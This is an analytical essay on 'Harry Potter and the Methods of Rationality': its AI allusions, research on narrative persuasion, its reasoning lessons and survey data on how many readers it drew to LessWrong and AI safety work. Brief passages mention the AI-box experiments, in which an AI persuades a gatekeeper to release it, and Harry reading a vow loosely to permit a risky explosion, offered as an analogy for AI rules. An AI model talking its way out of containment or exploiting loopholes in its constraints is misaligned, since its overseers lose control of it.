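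Six chapters later Yudkowsky makes the same case through emotion. Hermione has just brought Harry back from the Dementor's attack by kissing him. When he faces the Dementor, a shadow of death, again, he thinks of humanity spreading to the stars and of distant descendants who will not learn that death ever existed until they are old enough to bear it, and this thought powers his new charm. The scene adds hardly any argument that could convince a reader who wasn't convinced by chapter 39. But by now the reader wants Harry to win, and in this scene he can win only by refusing to accept death.

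The image seems to have stayed with people. Ten years after the ending, a commenter on Gretta's interview mentioned this passage and said such moments stood out more than the action. Harry thinks of the same descendants again in chapter 115, when he is deciding what to do with the defeated Voldemort. He asks himself what the "children's children's children" would want, and concludes that they wouldn't want even Voldemort to suffer for no purpose. Readers thus learn to judge present actions from the point of view of people in the far future.

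The problem gets bigger in *Chapter 119* of HPMOR, when Harry reads a letter that Dumbledore left for him to open after defeating Voldemort. Dumbledore had once listened to every recorded prophecy and learned that the world was heading for destruction. Many of the prophecies named people who would destroy it, including Harry. But those about Harry had a loophole, since they said he would "end the world" but never that he would "end life". So Dumbledore gambled everything on Harry, hoping he could somehow bring the world's people through alive.

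Harry starts thinking about plans that would take billions of years and has to bring himself back to the present. He asks what he must do first to save the world, and then what he must do today. That question suits a reader looking for a purpose. In the story, Voldemort is gone but the larger danger remains, and being young is no excuse. Yudkowsky's last appeal for MIRI staff accompanied this chapter.

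### Where AI comes in

A reader could finish the story without noticing that its author worked on AI, which fits his 2010 statement that he didn't want to mix Friendly AI into it. The story does contain a few clear references for people who already know his work.

The plainest example is in chapter 109. The inscription on Rowling's magic mirror, read backwards, says that it shows "not your face but your heart's desire". In Yudkowsky's version, the last words are "your coherent extrapolated volition". He coined this term in 2004 for what he thought a very powerful AI should aim at, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

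The instructions for the final exam contain more of this vocabulary. Yudkowsky tells readers that talking can't change Voldemort's "utility function", a term from decision theory for what an agent is trying to achieve. He also says they can't just answer that Harry should persuade Voldemort "to let him out of the box". This alludes to his AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text alone, to release it. And he cites "Vinge's Principle", which he named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It is the idea that you can't predict exactly what a mind will do unless you are at least as smart as it is. A highly intelligent AI is hard to predict for the same reason.

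Other passages work as analogies whether or not he intended them that way. One of the best is Harry's vow in chapter 113 never to risk destroying the world, which Voldemort uses to constrain someone who may become more powerful than he is. In the next chapter, Harry immediately starts looking for what the vow still allows. He points out that it doesn't require him to act, and he judges that it permits a large explosion because he is "reasonably certain" that the explosion wouldn't end the world. Voldemort is horrified, since Harry might be wrong. People who try to write rules for AI systems have the same difficulty, because a rule against taking risks depends on how the system estimates risk.

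The history of magic gives another analogy. Chapter 23 describes the Interdict of Merlin, which stops anyone from learning powerful spells from books, so they can pass only from one living mind to another. Even su3su2u1, who gave the story one and a half stars out of five, listed this among its clever inventions in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*. Yudkowsky explained the background to Gretta with his "Nested Nerfing Hypothesis", in which magic repeatedly becomes powerful enough to threaten civilisation. Each time, someone weakens it ("nerfs" it, in gamers' slang) just in time, and later generations find ways round the restriction until the danger returns. The laws of physics might be an early restriction of this kind.

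Yudkowsky offered this history as a way to make sense of Rowling's magic and didn't connect it with AI, though it can easily be read as a story about dangerous technology and safeguards that don't last. In the interview, he confirmed the history of magic and facts about the plot and characters, but he identified no passage as an AI analogy. The mirror and the exam instructions are safer evidence of deliberate AI parallels, since he used his own technical terms there. The vow and the Interdict may be deliberate too, or they may just reflect that he thought about AI risk most days.

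The story could prepare readers for AI risk even without these references. Someone who has come to believe that the world may end, that clever people can prevent it and that they shouldn't wait for the authorities only has to be persuaded that AI is the danger. Yudkowsky made that argument on LessWrong and in the Sequences rather than in the story.

### What research on stories suggests

Psychologists have tested whether stories change beliefs, though generally with much shorter stories. The central idea is "transportation", which *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines as absorption into a story. A transported reader pictures the scenes, feels strongly about them and pays little attention to anything else.

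In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall, then filled in questionnaires about how absorbed they had been and what they believed. More absorbed readers held more beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its sympathetic characters. It generally made no difference whether the researchers had presented the story as fact or fiction. This correlation doesn't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already agreed with the story might have enjoyed it more. To address this, Green and Brock later gave 258 participants different instructions on how to read. Those whose instructions made them less absorbed also agreed less with the story.

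A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is more useful for judging the size of the effect. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*, published by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard in 2016, found correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it. The correlation was 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people), 0.19 for attitudes (40 studies, 7,132 people) and 0.17 for intentions. It was 0.23 for behaviour, but that figure came from only five studies with 978 people.

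These effects are small but real. Suppose half the people in a study have read a story that supports some belief, and half of everyone in the study holds that belief. A correlation of 0.17 would mean that about 58 or 59% of the readers hold it, against 41 or 42% of the others. If a story with hundreds of thousands of readers moved even a tenth as large a share of them towards AI safety, that would matter a great deal. But agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire is far easier than choosing a career, and these averages don't show how often agreement leads to a career.

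HPMOR's length could make its effect larger or smaller than the average. Readers spend dozens of hours with Harry, and those who followed the serial had years to discuss him with other fans. Green and Appel (2024) write in a research review that stories change people "at least temporarily". A long serial can renew that effect with each chapter. Familiarity should also help. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 undergraduates read a story about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion, and those with relevant knowledge or experience were more absorbed in it. Most HPMOR readers already knew Hogwarts from the seven Harry Potter books.

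Experimenters choose who reads which story, but HPMOR's readers chose it themselves and could stop whenever they liked. Those who finished it probably agreed with more of it at the start than those who gave up, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the story's influence.

In Green and Brock's second experiment, with 69 people, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer "false notes", meaning things in the text that seemed wrong or contradictory. Absorption appears to persuade partly by making people less critical. Yudkowsky, however, wanted his readers to look for contradictions, and many did so for years. This may have protected them from being persuaded uncritically. But most of the puzzles were about who Quirrell was or how a spell worked, and a reader could examine those carefully while hardly questioning whether one person ought to feel responsible for the whole world.

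## Does the story teach sound reasoning?

Yudkowsky named many of HPMOR's chapters after ideas from psychology and the philosophy of science, such as "Positive Bias" and "The Planning Fallacy". Clearer Thinking (2015), a website about making better decisions, recommended the story to people who want to learn such ideas. The story's best-known psychology lessons are mostly sound. Its physics is much less reliable, and Harry often ignores his own advice, though Yudkowsky seems to have intended some of these lapses.

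### The 2-4-6 task

In chapter 8, Harry meets Hermione on the train to Hogwarts and sets her a puzzle. He writes down a rule for sets of three numbers and tells her that 2-4-6 fits it. She can propose as many other sets as she likes, and he will tell her whether each one fits. When she thinks she knows the rule, she has to say it and look at the paper.

Hermione tries 4-6-8, 10-12-14, 1-3-5 and −3, −1, 1. Harry says yes every time, and she concludes that the numbers must increase by two. He hints that the puzzle is harder than it looks, so she tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30. He says yes to both, and she decides that the numbers must go up by the same amount each time. The real rule is just that the numbers increase.

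The table shows the answer that each rule would give to some possible tests:

| Test | "Up by two" | "Up by equal steps" | "Increasing" (the real rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-6-8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2-5-8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1-2-10 | No | No | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | No |

Any set that goes up by two also increases, so 4-6-8 gets a yes under all three rules. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the yes has a probability of 1 whichever of the three is right, so it shouldn't change how Hermione ranks them. She could test such sets forever without discovering her mistake. To discover it, she has to try a set that breaks her own rule, such as 1-2-10. She did this once, with 2-5-8, and the yes disproved her first guess, but then she went back to looking for confirmation.

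Harry tells Hermione that she never tested a set that should have got a no. That is true of her final rule, though 2-5-8 should have got a no under her first one. He adds that she didn't get a single no, which is less helpful because a no can be uninformative too. In *Positive Bias*, Yudkowsky's essay on the same task, a student gets a no for 4-6-2 and then yeses for 4-6-8 and 10-12-14. That no can't distinguish "up by two" from "increasing", since 4-6-2 breaks both rules. A LessWrong post, *A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, calls Yudkowsky's advice about "twisty negative thinking" a bit confusing. It suggests asking whether your hypothesis is too strong, which is easier to remember and fits Hermione's mistake.

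The puzzle comes from a real experiment, which Wason (1960) reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Of the 29 psychology undergraduates who tried it, six (21%) announced the right rule at their first attempt, which matches Harry's statement that only 20% of adults succeed. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. Ten of the 22 got it right at their second attempt, so more than half the students succeeded within two attempts, which Harry doesn't mention. He also says that many people invent "fantastically complicated" rules, but the most common wrong answer in the experiment was Hermione's simple first guess. A few students did reword a rule after hearing that it was wrong, and apparently thought they had a new one.

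The six successful students tested eight sets on average before announcing a rule, against 3.7 for those who got it wrong. They were also far more willing to test sets that conflicted with their own ideas, with an average ratio of conflicting to compatible sets of 1.79, against 0.24 for the others. Wason considered some more innocent explanations, including that students used to number puzzles might have assumed only one rule could fit, but this would hardly explain the nine who went on to announce a second wrong rule. The lesson doesn't depend on these 29 students in London, because psychologists have repeated the task many times since and most people still tend to get it wrong at first.

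Yudkowsky then gives Hermione a second problem, as a good teacher would. Before the game, she had spilled a drink on her robes and watched the stain vanish. She guessed that the robes were enchanted and poured some of the drink on Harry's, where it vanished too. Now she asks when a spill should *not* vanish if the robes are enchanted, and pours some on the floor. It vanishes again, so the magic must be in the drink.

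### The planning fallacy

In chapter 6, Harry wants to buy a magical first-aid kit, and Professor McGonagall can't see why he would need one. He cites a study in which students gave the times by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish their homework. Only 13%, 19% and 45% of them, respectively, finished by those times. Harry recommends asking how long similar work took last time. For something entirely new, he says you should be pessimistic enough that things turn out better than you expected about as often as they turn out worse.

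This is good advice. Yudkowsky began the story shortly before psychologists discovered that many famous results in their field would not replicate, but the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, has held up well. But Harry isn't planning a project. su3su2u1, who wrote one of the harshest reviews, points out that underestimating the risk of an accident is optimism bias, a different mistake.

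Harry himself provides a better example in chapter 22. He is confident that wizards are wrong to think the exact words of a spell matter. To test this, he gives Hermione unfamiliar spells without telling her which ones he has altered. One spell, meant to produce a glowing bat, works only if she says "Oogely boogely" with the vowel lengths in a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2. Harry had spent a month planning experiments that would last until December, and the first one disproves the idea behind all of them. Hermione wonders whether to call his mistake overconfidence, the planning fallacy or "Harry Bias".

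He concludes that on a confusing problem you should find a quick, easy way to check your idea before putting much effort into it. Readers may remember this better than the percentages in chapter 6, because they have just seen what he went through to learn it.

### How magic is inherited

The experiment that shakes Draco's prejudice is the most ambitious in the story. Harry compares two theories. In the first, many genes each contribute a little magic, so marrying outsiders would gradually weaken wizards. In the second, a single gene determines whether someone can do magic. Wizards have two magical copies of it, non-magical people have none, and Squibs (people from wizarding families who can't cast spells) have one.

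The second theory predicts that a quarter of the children of two Squibs will be wizards, because each parent passes on the magical copy half the time and a wizard needs two magical copies (½ × ½ = ¼). Draco has asked the talking portraits at Hogwarts about such families and found 28 children, six of whom were wizards, compared with the seven the theory predicts.

Harry's procedure is good in several ways. Before he looks at Draco's numbers, he explains both theories and says what result he would accept. He tells Draco to leave out any family in which the portrait can name only the magical children, since those families would inflate the share of wizards. The result is informative despite the small sample. If the first theory predicted that one child in twenty would be a wizard, six or more wizards among 28 children would happen less than once in 400 tries.

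But Harry's conclusion goes further than the evidence. su3su2u1 proposes a third theory, in which one gene switches magic on and many others affect how well a wizard uses it. This theory also predicts that a quarter of the children will be wizards, but it allows that marriage to outsiders could weaken wizards. Draco's belief could therefore still be true, despite the test that Harry says has refuted it.

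The reviewer also argues that Harry's theory was false from the start, because Squibs are the children of wizards, and two parents with two copies of the magic gene each could never have a Squib child. This objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out the theory. Under Harry's theory, a wizard and a Squib would have Squib children half the time, and a secret affair could explain some of the other cases.

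Harry makes a more basic mistake before he gets to the genetics. He writes down as an "observation" that wizards are weaker than they were when Hogwarts was founded. His evidence is mostly the founders' reputation, and the portraits tell Draco that first-year spells were no stronger then. Harry had recently been thinking about N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that dozens of scientists "confirmed" in the early 1900s. As su3su2u1 notes, he missed a perfect chance to apply the lesson of N-rays.

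### Partial transfiguration

In chapter 28, Harry sets out to transform only part of an object, which wizards think is impossible. He begins sensibly by listing the known limits of magic, marking those that make the least scientific sense, and first tackling those that a wizard who knew no science would be unlikely to question.

He then tries to turn one spot on a rubber eraser into steel. It doesn't work when he thinks of the eraser as a collection of atoms, or in terms of quantum mechanics. It works when he thinks in terms of "timeless physics", a speculative view in which time is not a basic feature of the world. Harry takes his success as a sign that he has seen reality as it is.

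According to su3su2u1, this confuses the map with the territory, which is the mistake Harry thinks he is correcting. Physicists can often express one theory, such as quantum mechanics, in several mathematical forms that make identical predictions, so no experiment can show that one form is the true one. Harry chooses a form he likes and treats it as what the world is made of.

The method works in the story, but Harry hasn't shown why. By the time he succeeded, he had made several attempts and grown more determined, and either could have made the difference. He could have tested this by asking another wizard to try as many times without the physics. Hermione comes close to this objection when she suggests that he succeeded because he had "read lots of books", not because of their experiments, and Harry has no answer. Partial transfiguration later saves his life, which makes it the most valuable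 discovery in the story, and it owes more to what he already knew than to the experimental method he praises.

### Errors of fact

su3su2u1 claims a doctorate in a science and nearly a decade of work on calculations for finding the Higgs boson. The person who archived the review mentions a controversy over the reviewer's identity, so it is safer to judge the arguments than the credentials. The overall verdict is that most of the story's scientific references are wrong, and that only readers who look them up will learn much from them.

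For example, when McGonagall turns into a cat, Harry protests that violating the conservation of energy would destroy "unitarity" and allow signals to travel faster than light. The reviewer is right that Harry has muddled this. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time. Unitarity means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to one, and it can hold even if energy isn't conserved.

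But su3su2u1 also mocks Harry for staying calm a moment earlier, when McGonagall levitated his father. Harry's calm is defensible, because her turning into a cat is the bigger shock. Lifting a man by a metre takes less than 1,000 joules, which a wizard might draw from somewhere. If McGonagall weighs 60 kg and the cat 4 kg, the missing mass is equivalent to about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 1,200 megatons of TNT.

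In other places Harry presents a disputed theory as established. Chapter 27 states as fact that people understand others by simulating them in their own brains. su3su2u1 asked a friend with a doctorate in the field, who said there was fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of this theory. In chapter 24, Harry says that human intelligence evolved mainly because our ancestors were trying to outwit one another, and calls rival explanations "crazy". Researchers still debate this hypothesis.

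The reviewer also makes at least one mistake about reasoning. In chapter 20, Quirrell doubts that Harry has really forgiven some older pupils who have just beaten him. He argues that a truly good person would rarely react so graciously, while a boy pretending to be good might well do so. su3su2u1 denies that this has anything to do with Bayesian evidence, but comparing how likely an action is under two explanations is how Bayes' theorem works. The reviewer has a stronger objection to Quirrell's statement that nothing Harry does could convince him, since someone who would draw the same conclusion from any evidence isn't learning from it.

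### Does Harry practise what he preaches?

More broadly, su3su2u1 objects that Harry mostly solves problems by thinking hard and announcing the answer. In chapter 14, he decides that a magical drink called Comed-Tea makes people want to drink it just before something funny happens. He doesn't test this, although he lectured Hermione about testing six chapters earlier. When he is in real trouble, he usually relies on his Time-Turner, a device for travelling a few hours into the past. By about chapter 25, su3su2u1 could find no important event that had depended on Harry's rationality.

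su3su2u1 argues that a guide who is sometimes wrong on purpose is a terrible teacher, because a beginner can't tell which statements to trust. su3su2u1 is anticipating the obvious defense of Harry's mistakes, that he is eleven and Yudkowsky meant him to make them.

The reply works well for Harry's overconfidence. After the glowing bats, he bangs his head against a wall while Hermione explains what he did wrong. In chapter 28, just before he discovers partial transfiguration, he persuades her to make an ultra-strong thread by magic without asking a teacher whether it is safe. Hermione realises the danger over lunch and runs back to get him out of the room, and he later apologises to her. Readers can hardly miss that he was reckless. But the same stubbornness leads to his discovery, and Dumbledore congratulates him, so readers could conclude that the risk was worth it.

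It works much less well for the physics. Nobody at Hogwarts knows enough to correct Harry about unitarity, and his mistake has no bad consequences for him, so a reader without a physics background has no way to notice it. If Yudkowsky planted such errors deliberately, he gave readers none of the clues that he gave them for the plot.

Harry's manner may also get in the way of the lessons. Hermione resents his "oh-so-superior tone" during the number puzzle, and su3su2u1, who used to teach undergraduates, says that putting pupils on the defensive is a bad way to start. HPMOR Podcast's fan show *We Want MoR* (2019) called Harry a "pretentious prick" in its episode on this chapter and asked whether the audience was supposed to like or hate him. su3su2u1 wondered whether the story taught anyone anything, or just let people who already knew the material feel superior to Harry's victims.

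### Do readers reason better afterwards?

No well-known study has tested HPMOR's readers before and after reading it, or compared them with similar people who read something else. The available evidence is anecdotal. In *Positive Bias* (2014), a blogger copied out the number puzzle as a reminder to try it on someone, which suggests that at least one reader wanted to use the lesson. Even su3su2u1 learned about the simulation theory of empathy by checking what Harry said about it. Harry describes the limits of such evidence in chapter 6, when he tells McGonagall that his own experiences are "only anecdotal evidence" and don't carry the weight of a replicated, controlled study.

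A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers to read roughly the first twenty chapters of the story or another novel of similar length, then give both groups reasoning problems a few months later. The problems would have to look different from those in the story, because someone who has read chapter 8 can solve the 2-4-6 task from memory and still look only for confirming evidence when choosing a university or arguing about politics.

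There is some reason to expect readers to benefit if they practise. Psychologists have found that people make better judgements when they deliberately ask why their first view might be wrong, which is close to what Hermione learns to do with the drink. Wason's results are also weak evidence that training helps. None of the eleven first-year students got the rule right first time, while six second- and third-years did, though with such small numbers this could easily be chance. Students with a science background did no better than those from the arts.

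Wason thought people could learn scientific method, but would also need a willingness to be proved wrong before they were ready to use it outside science. A novel might encourage that willingness better than a textbook, since readers see Hermione enjoy finding her mistake and Draco suffer over his. But they also see Harry repeatedly win by trusting his own cleverness, and some may prefer to copy that.

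## How many members of the rationalist community came through the story?

In most years, between a fifth and a little over a quarter of respondents to the LessWrong census, a voluntary online survey of the site's users, say they found the site through HPMOR. According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, Scott Alexander started the survey and others have since taken it over. It usually includes the question "How did you find out about Less Wrong?", and the results have listed HPMOR as a separate answer since 2011.

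### The results by year

The table covers seven censuses. It leaves out those of 2016, 2017 and 2020.

| Year | Respondents | Came through HPMOR | Share as published | Share of all respondents | Had read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 196 | 18% | 18% | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 | 22.1% | 22% | 659 (55.7%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 | 24.4% | 24% | 912 (55.7%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 | 25.6% | 26% | 897 (59.7%) |
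| 2022 | 186 | 51 | 28.8% | 27% | – |
| 2023 | 558 | 149 | 28.5% | 27% | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 57 | 21.9% | 20% | – |

The table has two columns of shares because the published figures from 2022 on exclude people who skipped the question, which makes them slightly too high to compare with the earlier ones. A dash marks a missing figure. Yudkowsky was still writing the story during the first four censuses, so "all of it" in the last column means all the chapters that existed at the time in those years.

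HPMOR was the third most common answer in *2011 Survey Results*, behind 302 people who had been around since Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong, and 259 who had followed a link from another blog. Links were still ahead in *2014 Survey Results*, with 464 people to HPMOR's 385, but that answer combined a great many sites. The most successful single blog in 2014, Alexander's Slate Star Codex, accounted for only 40 people, and other works of fiction together brought 17. Later censuses counted links from Alexander's blogs separately, and HPMOR then came first in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it brought 57 people, compared with 45 for Alexander's blogs and 33 who had heard of the site from a friend.

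I would not make much of the fall between 2023 and 2024. → 

The published share dropped from 28.5% to 21.9%, which is barely more than chance could explain even if both groups had been random samples.

The latest results that are easy to find are from 2024, though there should be newer figures. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until early January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month. According to *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), the organiser copied the questions from 2024 with some changes.

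The story can't account for most of LessWrong's early growth. The census had 166 respondents in 2009, before HPMOR existed, and 1,090 in 2011. Without the 196 who came through the story, the 2011 census would still have had 894 respondents, more than five times as many as in 2009.

But many more people had read the story than had found LessWrong through it. In both 2013 and 2014, at least 512 respondents had read every chapter but found the site in some other way. The story may have led some of them to stay, or to take the site's ideas more seriously. Others probably read it only because they were already on LessWrong, where people kept recommending it. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) includes a note telling the 18.5% who had never read the story that it's really good and where to find it.

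### Is it still bringing people in?

The 2024 results include a separate count for people who had been in the community for a year or less. Eight of these 42 people, or 19%, had come through HPMOR. That share would be impressive almost ten years after the last chapter, but the group is very small.

A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain such a figure is. It gives the range of true shares that would fit the result reasonably well if the respondents were a random sample. The usual approximation is:

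share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of people)

For all 260 people who answered the question in 2024, this gives 21.9% ± 5.0 points, or about 17 to 27%. For the 42 newcomers, it gives 19.0% ± 11.9 points, or about 7 to 31%. Wilson's formula, which is better for small groups, gives 10 to 33%, so the story might have brought in anywhere from a tenth to a third of newcomers. Alexander's blogs came first among the newcomers with nine people, but a lead of one person is too small to be meaningful.

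The count may also be wrong. Elsewhere in the same results, only 26 people reported having been in the community for a year or less. The other 16 may have left that question blank, and blanks are easy to confuse with zeros in a spreadsheet.

The 2023 census has better evidence. Its organiser removed everyone who had been in the community for more than five years, and 65 of the remaining 302 people (21.5%, with a confidence interval of about 17 to 26%) had come through HPMOR. Apart from any who skipped the question about how long they had been members, these people had arrived at least three and a half years after the story ended. The story kept attracting people without new chapters or much publicity.

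Subtracting them from the total leaves 221 people who had been around longer, of whom 84 (38%) came through the story. This difference is too large to be chance. The obvious explanation is that HPMOR attracted more people while Yudkowsky was still writing it. But the people it attracted might also have stayed longer than others, or kept answering surveys longer. The census can't separate these possibilities.

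### How these users differed from the rest

When the 2012 data came out, Branwen used them to check whether the story had been a waste of time for building the community. He divided the respondents into those who had come through HPMOR and everyone else, and compared the averages:

| | Came through HPMOR | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| Students | 52% | 37% |
| Yearly income | $33,900 | $54,400 |
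| Self-reported IQ | 139.1 | 138.1 |
| Score on an online IQ test | 125.6 | 125.8 |

The differences in age, income and student numbers are far too large to be due to chance, and the IQ differences are small enough to ignore. Only about a third of respondents gave an IQ, though, and people with high scores are probably more willing to report them. Branwen concluded that Yudkowsky was "successfully corrupting the youth", but that it wasn't clear they were contributing much yet.

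The code Branwen posted contains a mistake. It stores the people who came through HPMOR under the name "hpmor", then stores everyone else under the same name, which erases the first group. Every test then compares "hpmor" with itself, which would produce two identical averages. The averages he reported differ, so he must have used two names when he ran it. When a reader asked about this, he explained that a search-and-replace had gone wrong when he prepared the comment.

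This doesn't affect the table, because it is obvious which group was younger and had more students. It does matter for Branwen's claim that the HPMOR group was less active, which he based on its earning less karma per month. Karma is the points that users receive when others vote for their posts and comments. In his output, the first group averaged 17.7 points a month and the second 12.8. If the HPMOR group came first, as it did in the other tests, it was the more active one. He may have switched the order for this test, but we can't tell from the code because both groups have the same name.

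The gap in monthly karma could easily be chance (p = 0.29). It looks more reliable on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.02), which gives less weight to a few very prolific users. Another user objected to comparing averages, since a small number of people write most of what matters in any community. Branwen then found that the leading HPMOR user would have ranked about tenth in the other group. The other group was 3.3 times as large, though, so a result like this would occur about one time in eleven even if the two groups were equally good at earning karma.

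The comparison was also unfair to the newer users. "Everyone else" included the veterans of Overcoming Bias, who made up more than a fifth of all respondents and had been able to collect karma for years longer. They probably also account for some of the gap in age and income.

Someone else in the discussion did separate the veterans, using four reasoning problems that CFAR had contributed to the census. The veterans got 74% right, the HPMOR group 64% and the remaining respondents 66%. The HPMOR group did slightly better than the remaining respondents on a problem about the law of large numbers (85% against 81%) but worse on the decoy effect (41% against 49%), in which adding a poor option changes people's choice between two better ones. Overall, they reasoned about as well as other people who arrived after the site's founding. This is weak evidence about whether the story teaches reasoning,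 because many people in the other two groups had also read it.

The HPMOR group's politics were almost identical to those of the 2012 respondents as a whole, at 37% liberal, 30% libertarian and 30% socialist. The veterans were 42% libertarian. About 14% of the people who came through the story were women, compared with about 10% of all respondents, a difference that *2012 Survey Results* calls "pretty minor".

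### Who answers the census

The respondents are mostly young men who work with computers. Their average age rose from 27 in 2011 to 28 in 2014 and 32 in 2024. Men made up 89% of respondents in 2011 and 87% in 2014. In 2024, when the question was about sex at birth, 92% answered male. The share of women tripled between 2009 and 2011, a period that included the first year and a half of HPMOR, but only to 8.4%.

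The share of respondents who were students fell from 43% in 2011 to 19% in 2024. The high 2011 share fits a community that was recruiting through a school story. The share whose field was AI rose from about 4% to 15% over the same period, and another 37% of the 2024 respondents worked in or studied practical computing, such as programming. "AI" here covers any work in the field, including building ordinary commercial products, so these figures don't show how many people were in AI safety. About half of the 2024 respondents lived in the United States.

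These figures describe everyone who answered, however they found the site. Nobody seems to have used the recent data to repeat Branwen's comparison, so it is unclear whether HPMOR still attracts people younger than the rest.

### People the census misses

The number of census respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 279 in 2024. The organiser blamed the latest drop largely on having less time for publicity during a busy December, so the community may not have shrunk by the same proportion. But a small voluntary sample is more likely to consist of enthusiasts. Of the 2024 respondents, 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, compared with 23% in 2011, and just over half had answered an earlier census.

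Even the large early censuses missed many people. *2012 Survey Results* mentions people whose lives plausibly centred on the community but who never took the survey. A user had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments on the site, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. The gap is wider now. In a survey of Alexander's blog readers at about the time of the 2024 census, 700 people called themselves rationalists or "Less Wrongers" and another 2,396 said "sorta", which together is eleven times the number of census respondents.

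It is hard to say which way this biases the result. People who love the story may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about the community it led them to. Publicity could also bring in more of the story's fans. In 2023, 16 respondents had found the census through *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, a podcast co-hosted by Eneasz Brodski, who also made the HPMOR audio version. But even if all 16 had come to LessWrong through the story, removing them would lower the story's share only from 28.5% to about 26%.

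### One answer, years later

Respondents can give only one answer to the question, although many people find a community in several steps. In the discussion of the 2013 results, one user described using HPMOR to get others to join, by recommending the story and telling people to try LessWrong if they finished it and wanted more. Someone who arrived that way could truthfully answer either "HPMOR" or "a friend".

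Many respondents are also trying to remember something that happened years ago. The organiser of the recent censuses came through HPMOR and remembered an author's note that told readers to visit LessWrong. The organiser later checked the chapters on FanFiction.Net and found such a reminder in only one or two notes. That may have been enough, and Yudkowsky's pen name there was "Less Wrong" anyway, but the organiser had evidently remembered the reminders as more frequent than they were. One respondent to the 2014 census gave a long, mock-epic answer about the "Before Time" that amounted to having forgotten where the link was. In 2023, four people said both that they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days and that they had joined within the past five years, long after those days were over. *2022 Survey Results* reports that all 179 people who answered the question said they had filled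 in the survey honestly and accurately, but its author plainly didn't believe that they all had.

Errors like these probably don't change the overall result, since HPMOR has had a similar share in censuses more than ten years apart. A long story is easier to remember than a link, which may inflate HPMOR's share if people who came across several mentions of LessWrong tend to credit the most memorable one.

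### Readers who never joined

The census shows what share of LessWrong users came from HPMOR. It doesn't measure the share of HPMOR's readers who went on to LessWrong, which must be much smaller. If 200,000 people have read a good part of the story, the 400 who named it in 2013 are one reader in 500. The number who joined because of it is certainly higher, since the community has had a lot of turnover and most members skip the census in any given year. But even 4,000 would be only 2% of those readers.

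Most of the others presumably went on to read something else. The census organiser once went on a date with a woman who had read HPMOR and a lot of other Harry Potter fan fiction but had no interest in LessWrong.

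## Did the story bring people into AI safety work?

The story very likely brought some people into AI safety work, but we can't tell how many from the available surveys. The LessWrong census doesn't help much because most people who join the site never work on AI safety. Surveys of people who do work on it are more useful, but they mostly record what respondents remember as important, not what they would have done without the story.

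### Open Philanthropy's survey

The best evidence is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what had led promising people to "longtermist priority work", its term for the work it considered most important for the long-term future. This mostly meant reducing AI risk, preventing pandemics, and building up effective altruism and related communities, so the results cover more than AI safety.

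People could take part only by invitation. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their attention since mid-2017. As a standard, it suggested that advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, although the questions took about three hours. They were an unusual group. According to Open Philanthropy, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

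Eli Rose carried out the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the organisation's grants for community building. The response rate was 89%, so non-respondents can't have distorted the results much. The invitation list is a bigger problem, because it left out anyone who had considered this work and then given up on it. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the survey "primarily data about success stories".

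### Where they first met the ideas

Rose read each person's account of how they got involved and tagged it with up to three sources that first introduced them to effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality. About 15% of the accounts got more than one tag.

Rose used HPMOR as an example of a difficult case. Suppose a friend mentions the story, and you read it, love it and end up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy would credit this to HPMOR rather than the friend. Rose reasoned that anyone could have mentioned the story, while "HPMOR has to be HPMOR", but admitted that the distinction might be a bad idea. It also assumes that HPMOR was irreplaceable, when another book or blog might have had the same effect on that reader.

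Open Philanthropy says that a "somewhat larger" percentage of its respondents came from LessWrong and from HPMOR than in the EA Survey, a much bigger survey open to anyone in effective altruism. HPMOR's share of the EA Survey was probably about 2% in 2019. If "somewhat larger" means 3 to 5%, the story was the first contact for about seven to eleven of Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents. This is only a guess, and some of them will have worked on pandemics or community building rather than AI safety.

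The survey may also understate the story's influence because advisers were looking for people they had noticed recently. They will have passed over many who followed the serial in its early years and were well established by 2017. The median respondent first encountered these ideas at age 20 in 2015, the year HPMOR ended.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents what the best age to hear about the ideas would have been, and the average answer was about 16. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. These answers are encouraging for anyone hoping to reach people through a story about a school, though adults may misremember how receptive they were at 16.

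### The rank of Yudkowsky's works

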